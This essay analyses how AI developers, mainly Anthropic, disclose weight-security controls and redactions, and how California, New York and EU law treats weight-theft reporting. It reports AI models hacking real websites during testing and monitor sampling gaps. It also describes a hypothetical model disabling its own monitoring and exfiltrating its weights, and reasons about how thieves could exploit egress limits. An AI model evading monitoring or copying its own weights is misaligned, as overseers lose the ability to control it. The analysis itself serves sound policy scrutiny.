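Most public knowledge of how a company guards its weights comes from the company itself. Developers readily explain what they want to prevent, and many name some of their controls, but they rarely publish how well those controls work. Knowing that a company has a control reveals little about how much protection it provides. For example, two companies could truthfully say that a second employee must approve access to model weights, even if one applied the rule to every copy and the other exempted a hundred engineers.

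### Seven layers of disclosure

A company describing its security can stop at any of seven layers. The table lists them roughly from most to least often made public, using two-party control as the example.

| Layer | What a reader would learn about two-party control |
|---|---|
| Aim | The company wants to prevent the theft of its weights |
| Attackers in scope | It expects to stop criminals but not, say, a state that recruits two employees |
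| Name of the control | A second employee must approve access |
| Coverage and exceptions | Which copies of the weights the rule covers, and who can bypass it in an emergency |
| Settings | How long an approval lasts |
| Test results | How often approvers accepted a fake request in an exercise |
| Breaches | Whether anyone has reached the weights without approval |

Breaches fit the order least well, because a company can keep a bad test result to itself but may have to report a breach, either because a law requires it or because outsiders have already noticed.

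Anthropic's documents on weight security usually reach the third layer. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it wants the weights of its stronger models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. It lists the attackers it doesn't expect to stop and describes ten controls in a sentence or two each. Only one description includes a specific setting, which requires users of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, and none includes a test result.

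### How coverage and test results change the picture

Anthropic has published much more about a different safeguard, its monitoring of AI agents inside the company. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 risk report gives the share of internal traffic that each monitor reads. One monitor reads only what the model writes and covers all the reasoning from commonly used agent software. A second, which also reads the prompts, checks 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other requests that involve tools, and 0.02% of everything else. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

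Knowing what share of requests Anthropic's monitor reads, a reader can work out roughly what it would miss. If the monitor picks requests independently, it has about a 2% chance of reading at least one of ten requests in which an agent misbehaves, and a 63% chance if there are 500. Nobody outside Anthropic can do a similar calculation for its weight controls, because the company hasn't published, for example, what share of the machines holding weights is behind an egress limit.

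Anthropic also publishes test results for safeguards against misuse and misbehaving models. Besides the test on 187 simulated attacks described earlier, the February report includes three smaller ones. The monitor caught all 37 attacks in a set from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It also caught 45 of 46 in another set and all five that researchers had edited into real records. Anthropic calls this an "early pilot evaluation" and notes that it did not test the filter that removes false alarms. The samples are so small that a monitor that misses about 8% of attacks could still catch all 37.

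In October, Anthropic reported on an automated system for attacking the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. The company tested the system on eight questions against each of three generations of classifiers, and compared the results with those from its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 cases and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

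There are no comparable results for the ten weight controls, although Anthropic planned in 2024 to have outside specialists simulate attacks by insiders and through software suppliers. One possible reason is that anyone with an account can attack a classifier and find out how strong it is. Attackers can't test the company's internal network as freely, so a published result might tell them something new.

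Anthropic has been fairly open about breaches by the standards of the industry, but it chooses how much detail to give. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had found errors in its "training, monitoring, evaluation, and security processes". It didn't consider the errors a significant danger for a model of that ability, but said the same standard of care would not be enough for more capable models. The August report describes several incidents at length, including one in which contractors at outside firms obtained a key to unreleased models. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said nobody had reached any weights in that case.

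US Representative Greg Casar has pressed Anthropic for more information about its models' behavior in testing. After a review of 141,006 test runs, the company disclosed three incidents in which, according to thezvi, its models had hacked real websites. A follow-up letter from Casar's office lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which models and period the review covered, whether there were other incidents, and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. The last question matters for weight security because the answer would help show whether a misbehaving model could reach its own weights.

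### Anthropic's account of its weight controls since 2024

Anthropic published its longest list of controls before it had put all of them in place. On the web page where it records changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) keeps a description from October 2024 of what it planned for its ASL-3 standard. The security part has 17 headings. Some of the plans are quite specific:

- Researchers would get tools that let them work without direct access to the weights.
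- Laptops that missed important software updates would lose access until someone updated them.
- The company would plant fake model weights to catch intruders.
- Specialists would sweep its offices for listening devices.

The company called the plans non-binding and said it had balanced transparency against protecting sensitive details. The list gives no settings or results, though a plan would not be expected to include results.

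In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had met the standard and also made the standard easier to meet. Until then, its policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version also excluded sophisticated insiders working for themselves and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote, but it also published a marked-up copy of the policy showing the changes.

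Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider, which appears in a footnote, covers anyone who can request access to systems that process weights. The footnote doesn't give a number, so the excluded group could be a small team or a large part of the engineering staff.

Anthropic publishes which attackers are out of scope for its security, so critics can object to the choice. thezvi argues that excluding states is no longer acceptable now that the company has an internal model, known only as "Model 2", that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. ai.rud.is, however, credits Anthropic with naming the gap instead of "papering over it". Anthropic also said in August that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks.

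The redactions became harder to interpret between February and August. In the February report, Anthropic noted that it had removed some content from the description of two-party control for public safety, so readers know which control the missing text concerns. The company also removed a whole appendix, including its title. The appendix's position, immediately before the one on weight security, is weak evidence of its subject.

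According to ai.rud.is, the ten controls were the same in August, but the redacted caveats could concern any six of them. As argued in an earlier section, two-party control and egress limits matter most once an attacker has taken over an engineer's laptop. If all 210 possible sets of six controls were equally likely, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of those two has a withheld caveat. Given the February note, two-party control is more likely than most of the controls to have one.

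A caveat could be minor, such as an old system that the company is about to switch off, or serious, such as a way around the control that any competent attacker would find. Readers know only that most of the listed controls have some limit that Anthropic thought worth recording but unsafe to publish.

The unchanged list also makes one of Anthropic's promises hard to check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keeping its protections at least as strong as they are now and to publishing updates in its risk reports. But the company could double or halve the permitted rate of outgoing data without changing any of the ten names on the list, so the list may hide improvements as well as failures.

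Readers sometimes cannot tell whether a developer has withheld anything. The August report includes a Claude model's review of the report's argument about misalignment. thezvi infers from this review that Anthropic has redacted something in full, at least for now, and points to a passage that the table of contents lists under evaluations of automated monitoring. thezvi's favourable opinion of the report depends on the withheld material not being much worse than the mistakes Anthropic published.

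### Why Anthropic redacts, and who can read the full text

Anthropic says it redacts text mainly when publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without a matching benefit to the public. It gave these reasons in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models (Anthropic, 2025) and repeated them in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6.

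The second reason is unrelated to theft and leaves the company to weigh its own commercial interests against the public's. Readers often can't tell which reason applied to a redacted passage. The notes on two-party control and the missing appendix are more helpful because both give public safety as the reason.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives training methods and the organisations Anthropic works with as examples of what the company leaves out of risk reports. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says it wants to protect intellectual property and to avoid "giving too much information about our current protections to threat actors".

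The August report adds a reason for withholding details that is specific to AI companies. Anthropic acknowledged that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring of AI agents, but described them only in the unredacted version. According to ai.rud.is, it withheld the descriptions to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Developers train models on text from the web, so a future model could presumably learn how to switch off its own monitoring from a published report.

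Anthropic gives the unredacted roadmap to all full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors. Technical staff and an internal Stress-Testing Team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's arguments, could read the redacted parts of the sabotage reports. The redactions therefore offer little protection against a spy on the staff. Someone who got a full-time job under a false identity, which the company treats as a real danger in its securities filing, would receive the full roadmap.

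Wide circulation does benefit the public, because employees who can compare the two versions can notice if the public one is misleading. Anthropic has a policy under which staff can report suspected breaches of its safety rules. Trusted outsiders who have read a withheld passage can also tell the public whether it matters without repeating what it says. In 2025 the company asked the Stress-Testing Team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to comment on whether the redactions in the pilot report were appropriate. It promised to ask the same of all reviewers of the Opus 4.6 report.

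That depends on what the outsider is free to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the terms of METR's latest review. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR changed some wording in response to the company's comments but did not change its conclusions. It expects different terms in future because Anthropic has announced that it will give independent evaluators more access. The review concerned misalignment, and the main account of weight security is in a separate appendix.

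Since April 2026 the trust has had the power to request a wider, outside review of a risk report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. According to thezvi, it had not requested one for the August report when that report came out. Thezvi thinks it should next time.

### How other developers compare

Other large developers set out their aims in safety frameworks, which are policies for handling dangerous abilities in their models. The table uses the 2025 editions and a 2024 OpenAI post about protecting its research systems. Companies revise these documents often, and later editions may contain more.

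| Developer | Security level or attacker named | Controls on weights named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminals and other non-state attackers, with listed exceptions | Ten "notable" controls |
| OpenAI | Its own "High" standard | Multi-party approval, limits on outgoing connections, monitoring |
| Google DeepMind | RAND levels 2 to 4, depending on the model's abilities | Few |
| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | Restricted access, layered defences, simulated attacks |
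| Meta | None | Access for a small team, and unspecified protection against hacking |
| xAI | A motivated non-state attacker | Few |

None of these frameworks reports how well the controls on weights perform. They differ mainly in how precisely they state the target.

Google DeepMind is the most precise. Its framework, quoted in the first section, recommends different RAND levels for models with different abilities, and readers can look up what RAND expects of each level. But these levels are targets for future models, and the framework doesn't show which level the company's defences have reached.

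Anthropic uses the same scale in its recommendations for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can automate AI research or replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons. For models that can automate AI research, it adds that a developer should be able to withstand malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including its chief executive. Anthropic says that it can't commit to meeting these recommendations alone, and its own plan contains projects and goals instead of a security level.

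OpenAI names fewer controls than Anthropic, but its 2024 post gives detail that the recent press reports lack. According to the post, access to storage holding sensitive weights requires approval from more than one person, and OpenAI's research systems can send data only to internet addresses on an approved list. Anthropic's egress limits instead restrict how fast data can leave. An address list blocks a thief who tries to send the weights to an unknown server, but gives no protection if the thief can use an approved one. The post describes research systems, so it doesn't establish whether the same rules apply to the servers that answer customers.

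Microsoft's framework goes into some detail about security measures that it presents as likely future requirements, not current practice. For models with the highest level of risk, Microsoft expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on the bandwidth between machines that hold weights and the outside world. The bandwidth limits are close to the hardware cap in the SL5 draft.

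Meta's and xAI's frameworks contain the least detail about security. Meta promises protection against hacking and theft for models it judges too dangerous to release, but for the most dangerous ones it limits this to what is technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI names the attacker it means to stop, which at least gives critics a claim to test. The newspaper account of Meta's restricted building and OpenAI's walled-off offices contained more about daily practice than either company's framework, but it concerned premises and staff, which visitors and former employees can describe.

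The comparison means little for models whose weights are public, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But a company that publishes its best model may still want to protect its unreleased models and training methods.

### What a security certificate covers

Many companies also cite certificates from outside auditors. These are better evidence than a company's own account because someone else has checked at least part of what the company says. But the underlying standards are written for businesses of every kind and weren't designed to measure how hard it would be for a particular attacker to steal a model's weights.

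| Certificate | What the auditor examines | What it leaves open about weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether the company's stated controls worked over a period, usually of several months | Whether those controls would stop a skilled attacker |
| ISO 27001 | Whether the company has an organised way of finding and managing security risks | How strong each control is |
| ISO 42001 | Whether it manages the risks of developing and using AI | Most questions about theft, which is a small part of the subject |

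SOC 2 is an auditor's report, not a certificate. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report is more informative because it covers how they operated over time. For both types, the company writes the description of its system and decides what to include, so an audit of the service that customers use might leave out the research machines where staff work on an unreleased model.

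Suppose an auditor tests a company's two-party control by checking 25 access requests for a second employee's approval. If 5% of all requests lacked that approval, there would be a 28% chance that none of them appeared in the sample. A larger sample would reduce that chance, but the audit still wouldn't detect an approver who accepts every request within seconds. It would also miss an intruder who took over a server without ever requesting access.

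ISO 27001 lists 93 controls, and a company can leave some out if it explains why. A certificate confirms that an accredited auditor found the company's security management system in order. It doesn't correspond to a level on RAND's scale, which ranks defences by the attackers they can stop. A company could manage its risks exactly as the standard requires and still decide to accept the risk of theft by a state, provided it properly recorded that decision.

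Anthropic's wording suggests that these standards are a starting point. In the February report, Anthropic says it has "attempted to broadly align" its weight security programme with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, while extending them to cover AI-specific risks to weights. Saying that a programme aligns with a standard is a weaker claim than saying it has passed an audit against it. Anthropic holds an ISO 42001 certificate, announced in January 2025, but it covers how the company manages AI in general.

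The details most useful to an outsider are usually in documents the public can't see. A SOC 2 report describes each control, how the auditor tested it and any failures the auditor found, so it gives more detail than anything a developer publishes about how it protects its weights. Companies normally show the report only to customers and business partners who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

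## What the law makes developers disclose

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make AI developers describe how they protect model weights and report certain incidents to a government office. The laws differ most on whether developers must report a theft of weights that has not yet harmed anyone.

### What California requires developers to publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its main duties apply to developers of these models whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that addresses ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company.

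The law doesn't define "unreleased". The word could describe weights that the developer hasn't published for download, which would include those of every closed model. It could also describe the weights of models that aren't yet in public use, which would let a developer leave out the models it already sells. The first reading is more natural, because the law has a separate term, "deploy", for making a model available to others. It also makes more sense, since a model is no less worth stealing once customers start using it.

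The law also leaves open how much detail a framework needs. A large developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators, says the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company could probably comply by naming its main controls without saying which copies of the weights they cover or how well they work.

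By law, a developer has to follow its published framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days along with a justification. If the developer breaks the framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A single maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The rule also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because it would be much harder to show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate access controls" than a promise of two-party control over every copy of its weights.

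### When a developer may redact

SB 53 lets a developer remove text from the documents it publishes under the law if this is necessary to protect:

- its trade secrets
- its cybersecurity
- public safety
- US national security.

The developer may also redact text to comply with another federal or state law. It must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it in the published version, but only as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

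The law doesn't require a company to weigh a trade secret against the public's interest in knowing it, and gives no agency a routine right to read the retained text. The attorney general could presumably obtain that text in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

These rules might not have changed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which withheld caveats on six of its ten controls for protecting model weights without identifying the six. The rules apply only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with SB 53, and the law requires a framework and a report on each new model, not a periodic report on overall risk. Even if the rules did apply, Anthropic could argue that naming the six controls would show attackers which ones are weak.

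A developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages it, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The rule somewhat limits selective redaction, because a company that published a reassuring summary and removed the facts that contradicted it could be misleading readers.

### When a theft counts as an incident

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury", so theft alone doesn't count. The legislative history supports this reading. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers narrowed some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", one of several changes made in response to the bill's opponents.

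The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the shorter deadline also applies only to critical safety incidents. A theft that hasn't yet injured anyone doesn't meet that definition, even if it is likely to lead to deaths soon.

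The law may treat a model that steals its own weights differently from a human thief. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that secretly disabled its monitoring and copied itself to an outside server could meet these conditions, while a criminal gang that copied the same file would not.

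SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers defines incidents more broadly, also including thefts that result in property damage or loss. The chapter protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, but the broader definition doesn't change what the company has to report. These employees can go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. An employee might therefore be free to report a theft that the company does not have to report.

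### New York's amended law

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, came closer to covering theft alone. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, that version defined an incident as an event giving "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The possible causes of that harm included the compromise or release of model weights. The theft of a dangerous model's weights could therefore have met this test before anyone used them.

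The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces this with California's definition, including its requirement of death or bodily injury. According to Pozza, Scott and White's summary in a legal journal, the governor signed the amendment in March 2026 and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Most of the act follows SB 53, including the size thresholds, the grounds for redaction and the five-year retention rule. It uses the same undefined phrase, "unreleased model weights". But it differs in three ways that matter here:

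- A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, including weight security.
- The deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours instead of 15 days. It starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to have a reasonable belief that one has.
- The maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for each later one.

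New York's publication duty could be the stronger of the two because it includes the words "in detail", but its grounds for redaction are just as broad. A company could write a detailed account of its controls and then redact much of it to protect its cybersecurity.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act (2024) directly requires developers to secure their most capable models. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, falls into this category. The European Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

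The Act doesn't say what is adequate. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

Under the safety and security chapter, a developer sets a security goal that names the attackers it means to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do now and are likely to do later. The chapter doesn't name states, but a developer whose model could speed up weapons research would find it hard to argue that it didn't expect a state to try to steal the weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard didn't cover theft by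 employees with access to weights, so it would fit this wording poorly as a company's entire goal.

The code avoids California's problem with the word "unreleased". A developer has to protect a model until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them, even if the model is already on sale. Models less capable than one that anyone can already download are exempt, so the commitment to protect a closed model can lapse once a more capable model is available to download.

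A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, its full framework and a report on each model that describes the security measures and how they meet the goal. The public gets only summaries, and only if publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company can leave out anything that would weaken its security or reveal sensitive commercial information. California and New York, by contrast, require every large developer to publish a framework but don't ask for a confidential full version.

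The Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. It defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and its examples include the exfiltration of model weights, whether by a person or by the model itself. A signatory that didn't report a theft because it had harmed nobody would be ignoring this deadline, though it could argue that the code can't extend the Act's definition to such a theft.

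### One theft under three laws

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large developer discovers that a human thief copied the weights of its best closed model in January. The developer has signed the EU code and sells the model in California, New York and the EU. As far as anyone knows, nobody has yet used the copy to hurt anyone.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer report the theft? | No | No | Yes, under the code |
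| Who must be told? | Nobody | Nobody | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| By when? | No deadline | No deadline | 6 March |
| Must anyone tell the public? | No | No | No |

If the thief later used the model to injure someone, the state deadlines would start once the developer discovered this or, in New York, once it had good reason to believe it. That could take a long time, because the developer would have no logs from the stolen copy to connect it to an attack. If the developer never makes the connection, it may never have to report the theft.

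The public might not learn of the theft even then. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Each state will publish a yearly summary, California from 2027 and New York from 2028, but will anonymise and combine the information about incidents. California's legislators justified the secrecy by saying that details could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to delay publication while a thief is still in the network, but a weaker one to withhold the company's name permanently. In the EU, the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect what companies tell the AI Office.

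The developer could say nothing about the theft, but if it told customers in April that nobody had ever taken its weights, it would risk breaking both states' rules on false statements. The attorney general could also sue if the theft succeeded because the developer had skipped a control promised in its framework, but would first have to find out about the theft.

Securities law might also require a company to disclose the theft. A 2023 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Losing the weights of a company's best model could well be material. But disclosure depends on whether the company is listed and how it judges the financial effect, not on how dangerous the model is.

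### Proposals that would count theft alone

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal published in June and aimed mainly at the US federal government, would set a different rule. It would make any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt. In the example above, the developer would have to tell a government agency by 16 March, 15 days after the discovery. The agency would share the report with other federal agencies and national laboratories, but the report would be exempt from public records laws.

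Unlike SB 53, the proposal doesn't cover unauthorised access to weights without evidence of copying. A company may know that an intruder reached the weights but not whether they copied them. The reporting deadline would run from when the company had facts leading it to a reasonable belief that a theft had occurred, which leaves much to its own judgement.

Anthropic's proposal would also let developers describe their security publicly "at a general level" and give the agency detailed documents on request. Developers would test their defences regularly and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found and their progress in fixing them. This would give the government much of the information that companies now keep to themselves, but the public might learn little more than Anthropic already publishes. Developers could redact information on grounds similar to California's, but the test for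 security is stricter, since publication would have to "materially compromise" security.

Members of Congress had also put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | Who would test models | Control over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
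| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block them |

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but note that most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Their comparison focuses on testing and the power to stop releases, neither of which would by itself require a company to report a theft.

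An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act dealt with theft directly. It counted unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, as an incident even if no harm resulted, according to a summary of the July bill from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). The post *Congress moves at tech pace* says the bill gave developers 72 hours to report incidents, down from 15 days in a previous draft. The reports would have gone to a new under secretary of commerce. Under the July bill, the developer in the example would have had until 4 March to report, two days less than under the EU code, and would also have had to report an intruder who reached the weights without copying them. The bill went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and Trahan has since revised it.

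The three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, so a federal rule wouldn't necessarily replace the laws in California and New York. Regulators in both states can already let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict, though New York would still require a copy of every report.

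## Whether explaining a control helps a thief

California and New York let a developer withhold details if publishing them would endanger its cybersecurity. Security specialists have argued since the nineteenth century about which details are dangerous to publish. Almost none of them want to publish passwords, and few think secrecy can make up for a bad design. They mostly disagree about details such as how a control works and how well it does in tests.

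### Kerckhoffs and Shannon

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. Under the second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher system must not need to be kept secret, and it should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Only the key has to stay secret, which is the piece of information, such as a word or number, that sets the system up for a particular user.

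Kerckhoffs's principle is advice on design, though people often cite it as an argument for publishing. An army could build a cipher that would stay secure even if its design were published, and still lock the manual in a safe.

Claude Shannon made the assumption more exact in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, which began as a confidential report in 1946. He assumed that the enemy knows every way the system can scramble a message and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender chose. Shannon expected some readers to find this unrealistic. He replied that the theory already covers an enemy who is unsure which system the sender is using, because that uncertainty counts as part of the key. He also argued that the assumption is pessimistic but safe, since designers must expect an enemy to find out their system eventually.

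An enemy's doubt about which type of cipher a sender uses can be counted as part of the key, but it usually adds little. If the sender could be using any of three types, the enemy has about three times as many possibilities to consider. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another already has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys.

A sender can also replace a leaked key within minutes, while a company whose network plan leaks may need years to build a different network. Much of what AI developers want to hide is more like the network plan, because it changes slowly and many employees know it.

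Shannon left "concealment systems" such as invisible ink out of his theory and called them primarily a psychological problem. Some of a developer's controls, particularly decoy files, are more like invisible ink than a cipher.

### When disclosure helps defenders

Cryptographers say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say loose lips sink ships. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, tried to work out in 2004 when each is right. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a synopsis of his article, describes two questions to ask about any disclosure: how much it helps attackers, and how much it helps defenders. Here are the four combinations, with examples from weight security:

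| Swire's category | Helps attackers | Helps defenders | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Little | A lot | The design of a hardware cap that many companies could use |
| Military | A lot | Little | Which files are decoys |
| Information sharing | A lot | A lot | A new flaw in a chip that several developers use |
| Public domain | Little | Little | The fact that a company uses passwords |

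Secrecy works best against a first attack, and much less well if attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Swire thought this was common in computing, because anyone can easily attack a firewall or a popular program many times. Disclosure helps defenders most if many outsiders use the system and nobody can inform only the honest ones or order all users to fix it.

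On a security mailing list, Aitel (2004) and Swire disagreed about how widely this applies. Aitel objected that an attacker needs only one copy of a program, because they can run it as often as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't true of software on someone else's system, to which an attacker may not have continuous access. Aitel's objection holds for an AI developer's public filters, while Swire's reply holds for its internal network.

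Some replies defend obscurity as an extra layer. Financial Cryptography (2004) notes that plenty of systems get security from obscurity, and that the skill is knowing when to break principles such as Kerckhoffs's. From the other side, Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objects that supporters of disclosure never proposed revealing every detail. These positions are compatible. A company can hide its network plan as long as its other defences would hold if the plan leaked, but the secrecy becomes a problem when the company treats it as a reason not to fix something.

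### Anderson's equivalence argument

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, argued that openness could help attackers and defenders equally. He first made the case in 2002, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, and developed it in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. In his model, a large system has many independent flaws, which testers find at random and fix at once. After t hours of testing, the chance that an attacker finds a flaw in the next hour is about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code.

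Suppose secrecy makes flaws four times as hard to find for everyone. After 10,000 hours, the testers have found only as many flaws as they would have found in 2,500 hours with full information, so more flaws remain. But the attacker also works at a quarter of the speed. The attacker's chance of finding a flaw in the next hour is therefore K ÷ (4 × 2,500), or K ÷ 10,000, the same as with an open system.

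The two effects don't cancel out for a developer's weight controls, because the developer's own security team knows the design. The team's 10,000 hours of testing count in full while an outside attacker works at a quarter of the speed, so the attacker's chance falls to K ÷ 40,000. If the developer published the design, outsiders would have to add 30,000 useful hours of testing to bring the chance back to that level. Anderson cites an estimate that flaws in mature software are three to five times as hard to find without the source code. On that estimate, outsiders would have to do two to four times as much testing as the developer.

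If the design of a widely used chip or program is published, outsiders may well find flaws that its developer missed. Anderson's example is a commercial product with dozens of paid testers before release and tens of thousands of outside testers afterwards. But even with a full description of one company's internal network, outsiders could only look for mistakes in the description, since they have no right to attack the network. This favours publishing the design of standard components and keeping quiet about how one company has installed them.

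It also assumes that an hour of the company's testing is as good as an hour of anyone else's. Anderson thinks hostile testers are much better than evaluators paid by the vendor. For about 20 years, banks protected cash-machine PINs with special processors that few people outside the payment industry studied. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. If a developer's internal tests are as gentle as the banks' apparently were, its 10,000 hours may be worth only a few hundred.

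Data on real programs suggest that neither openness nor secrecy determines how quickly people find flaws. Smith (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, examined up to a decade of records for popular open and closed software. Factors outside the software affected how quickly people found the first flaws much more than the software's own properties did.

### What a thief would learn about five controls

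How much a detail helps a thief depends on whether it reveals a control's name, design or settings. The ratings in this table are judgements based on the arguments above, not on experiments.

| Control | Value of its name | Value of its design | Value of its settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-enforced cap on outgoing data | Very low | Low | Low if the cap alone makes theft too slow, otherwise moderate |
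| Two-party control | Very low | Low if approvers are chosen at random | High for approvers' names |
| Detection threshold | Very low | Moderate | High, unless the company planned for a thief who knows it |
| Decoy files | Moderate | High | Very high |
| List of exceptions | Very low | Low | Very high |

Anthropic announced its egress limits in 2025 and the SL5 draft requires a hardware cap, so a competent thief already expects one. Publishing the design of a hardware cap is also fairly safe, because reading the specification doesn't let anyone change the device remotely. But the thief would learn which transfers avoid the cap, such as the encrypted drives that the SL5 draft allows between sites. Outside engineers would learn this too, and might notice a route the company had missed.

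How much it helps a thief to know the cap depends on what the company expects the cap to do. In Brown and colleagues' example, a cap of 300 megabytes a day would make stealing a heavily compressed model take about a year. Knowing the cap would let a thief calculate how long the theft would take, but wouldn't make it any faster.

If the cap is looser, the company relies on someone noticing unusual traffic, and a thief wants to know how much data he can send without being noticed. Suppose ordinary traffic uses 60% of a limit and anything above the limit sets off an alarm. A thief who knows this can use almost all of the remaining 40%, while one who has to guess might risk only 4% and take ten times as long. Instead of the exact limit, the company could publish a minimum time for a theft, for example that stealing any of its leading models over the network would take at least six months. The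 public could then hold the company to that claim without a thief learning the exact limit.

Two-party control is equally well known, and a good version of it works even if everyone knows the rules. Suppose 50 employees can approve access to weights, and a corrupt engineer has one accomplice among them. If the engineer can choose the approver, the request will succeed. If a computer chooses at random, the request goes to the accomplice only 2% of the time and otherwise to an honest colleague, who sees that someone has made a suspicious request. Publishing the rule doesn't improve the engineer's odds, because nobody can predict the random choice, which serves the same purpose as the key in Kerckhoffs's principle. But a list of the 50 approvers would help a thief a great deal, since it shows whom to bribe or deceive.

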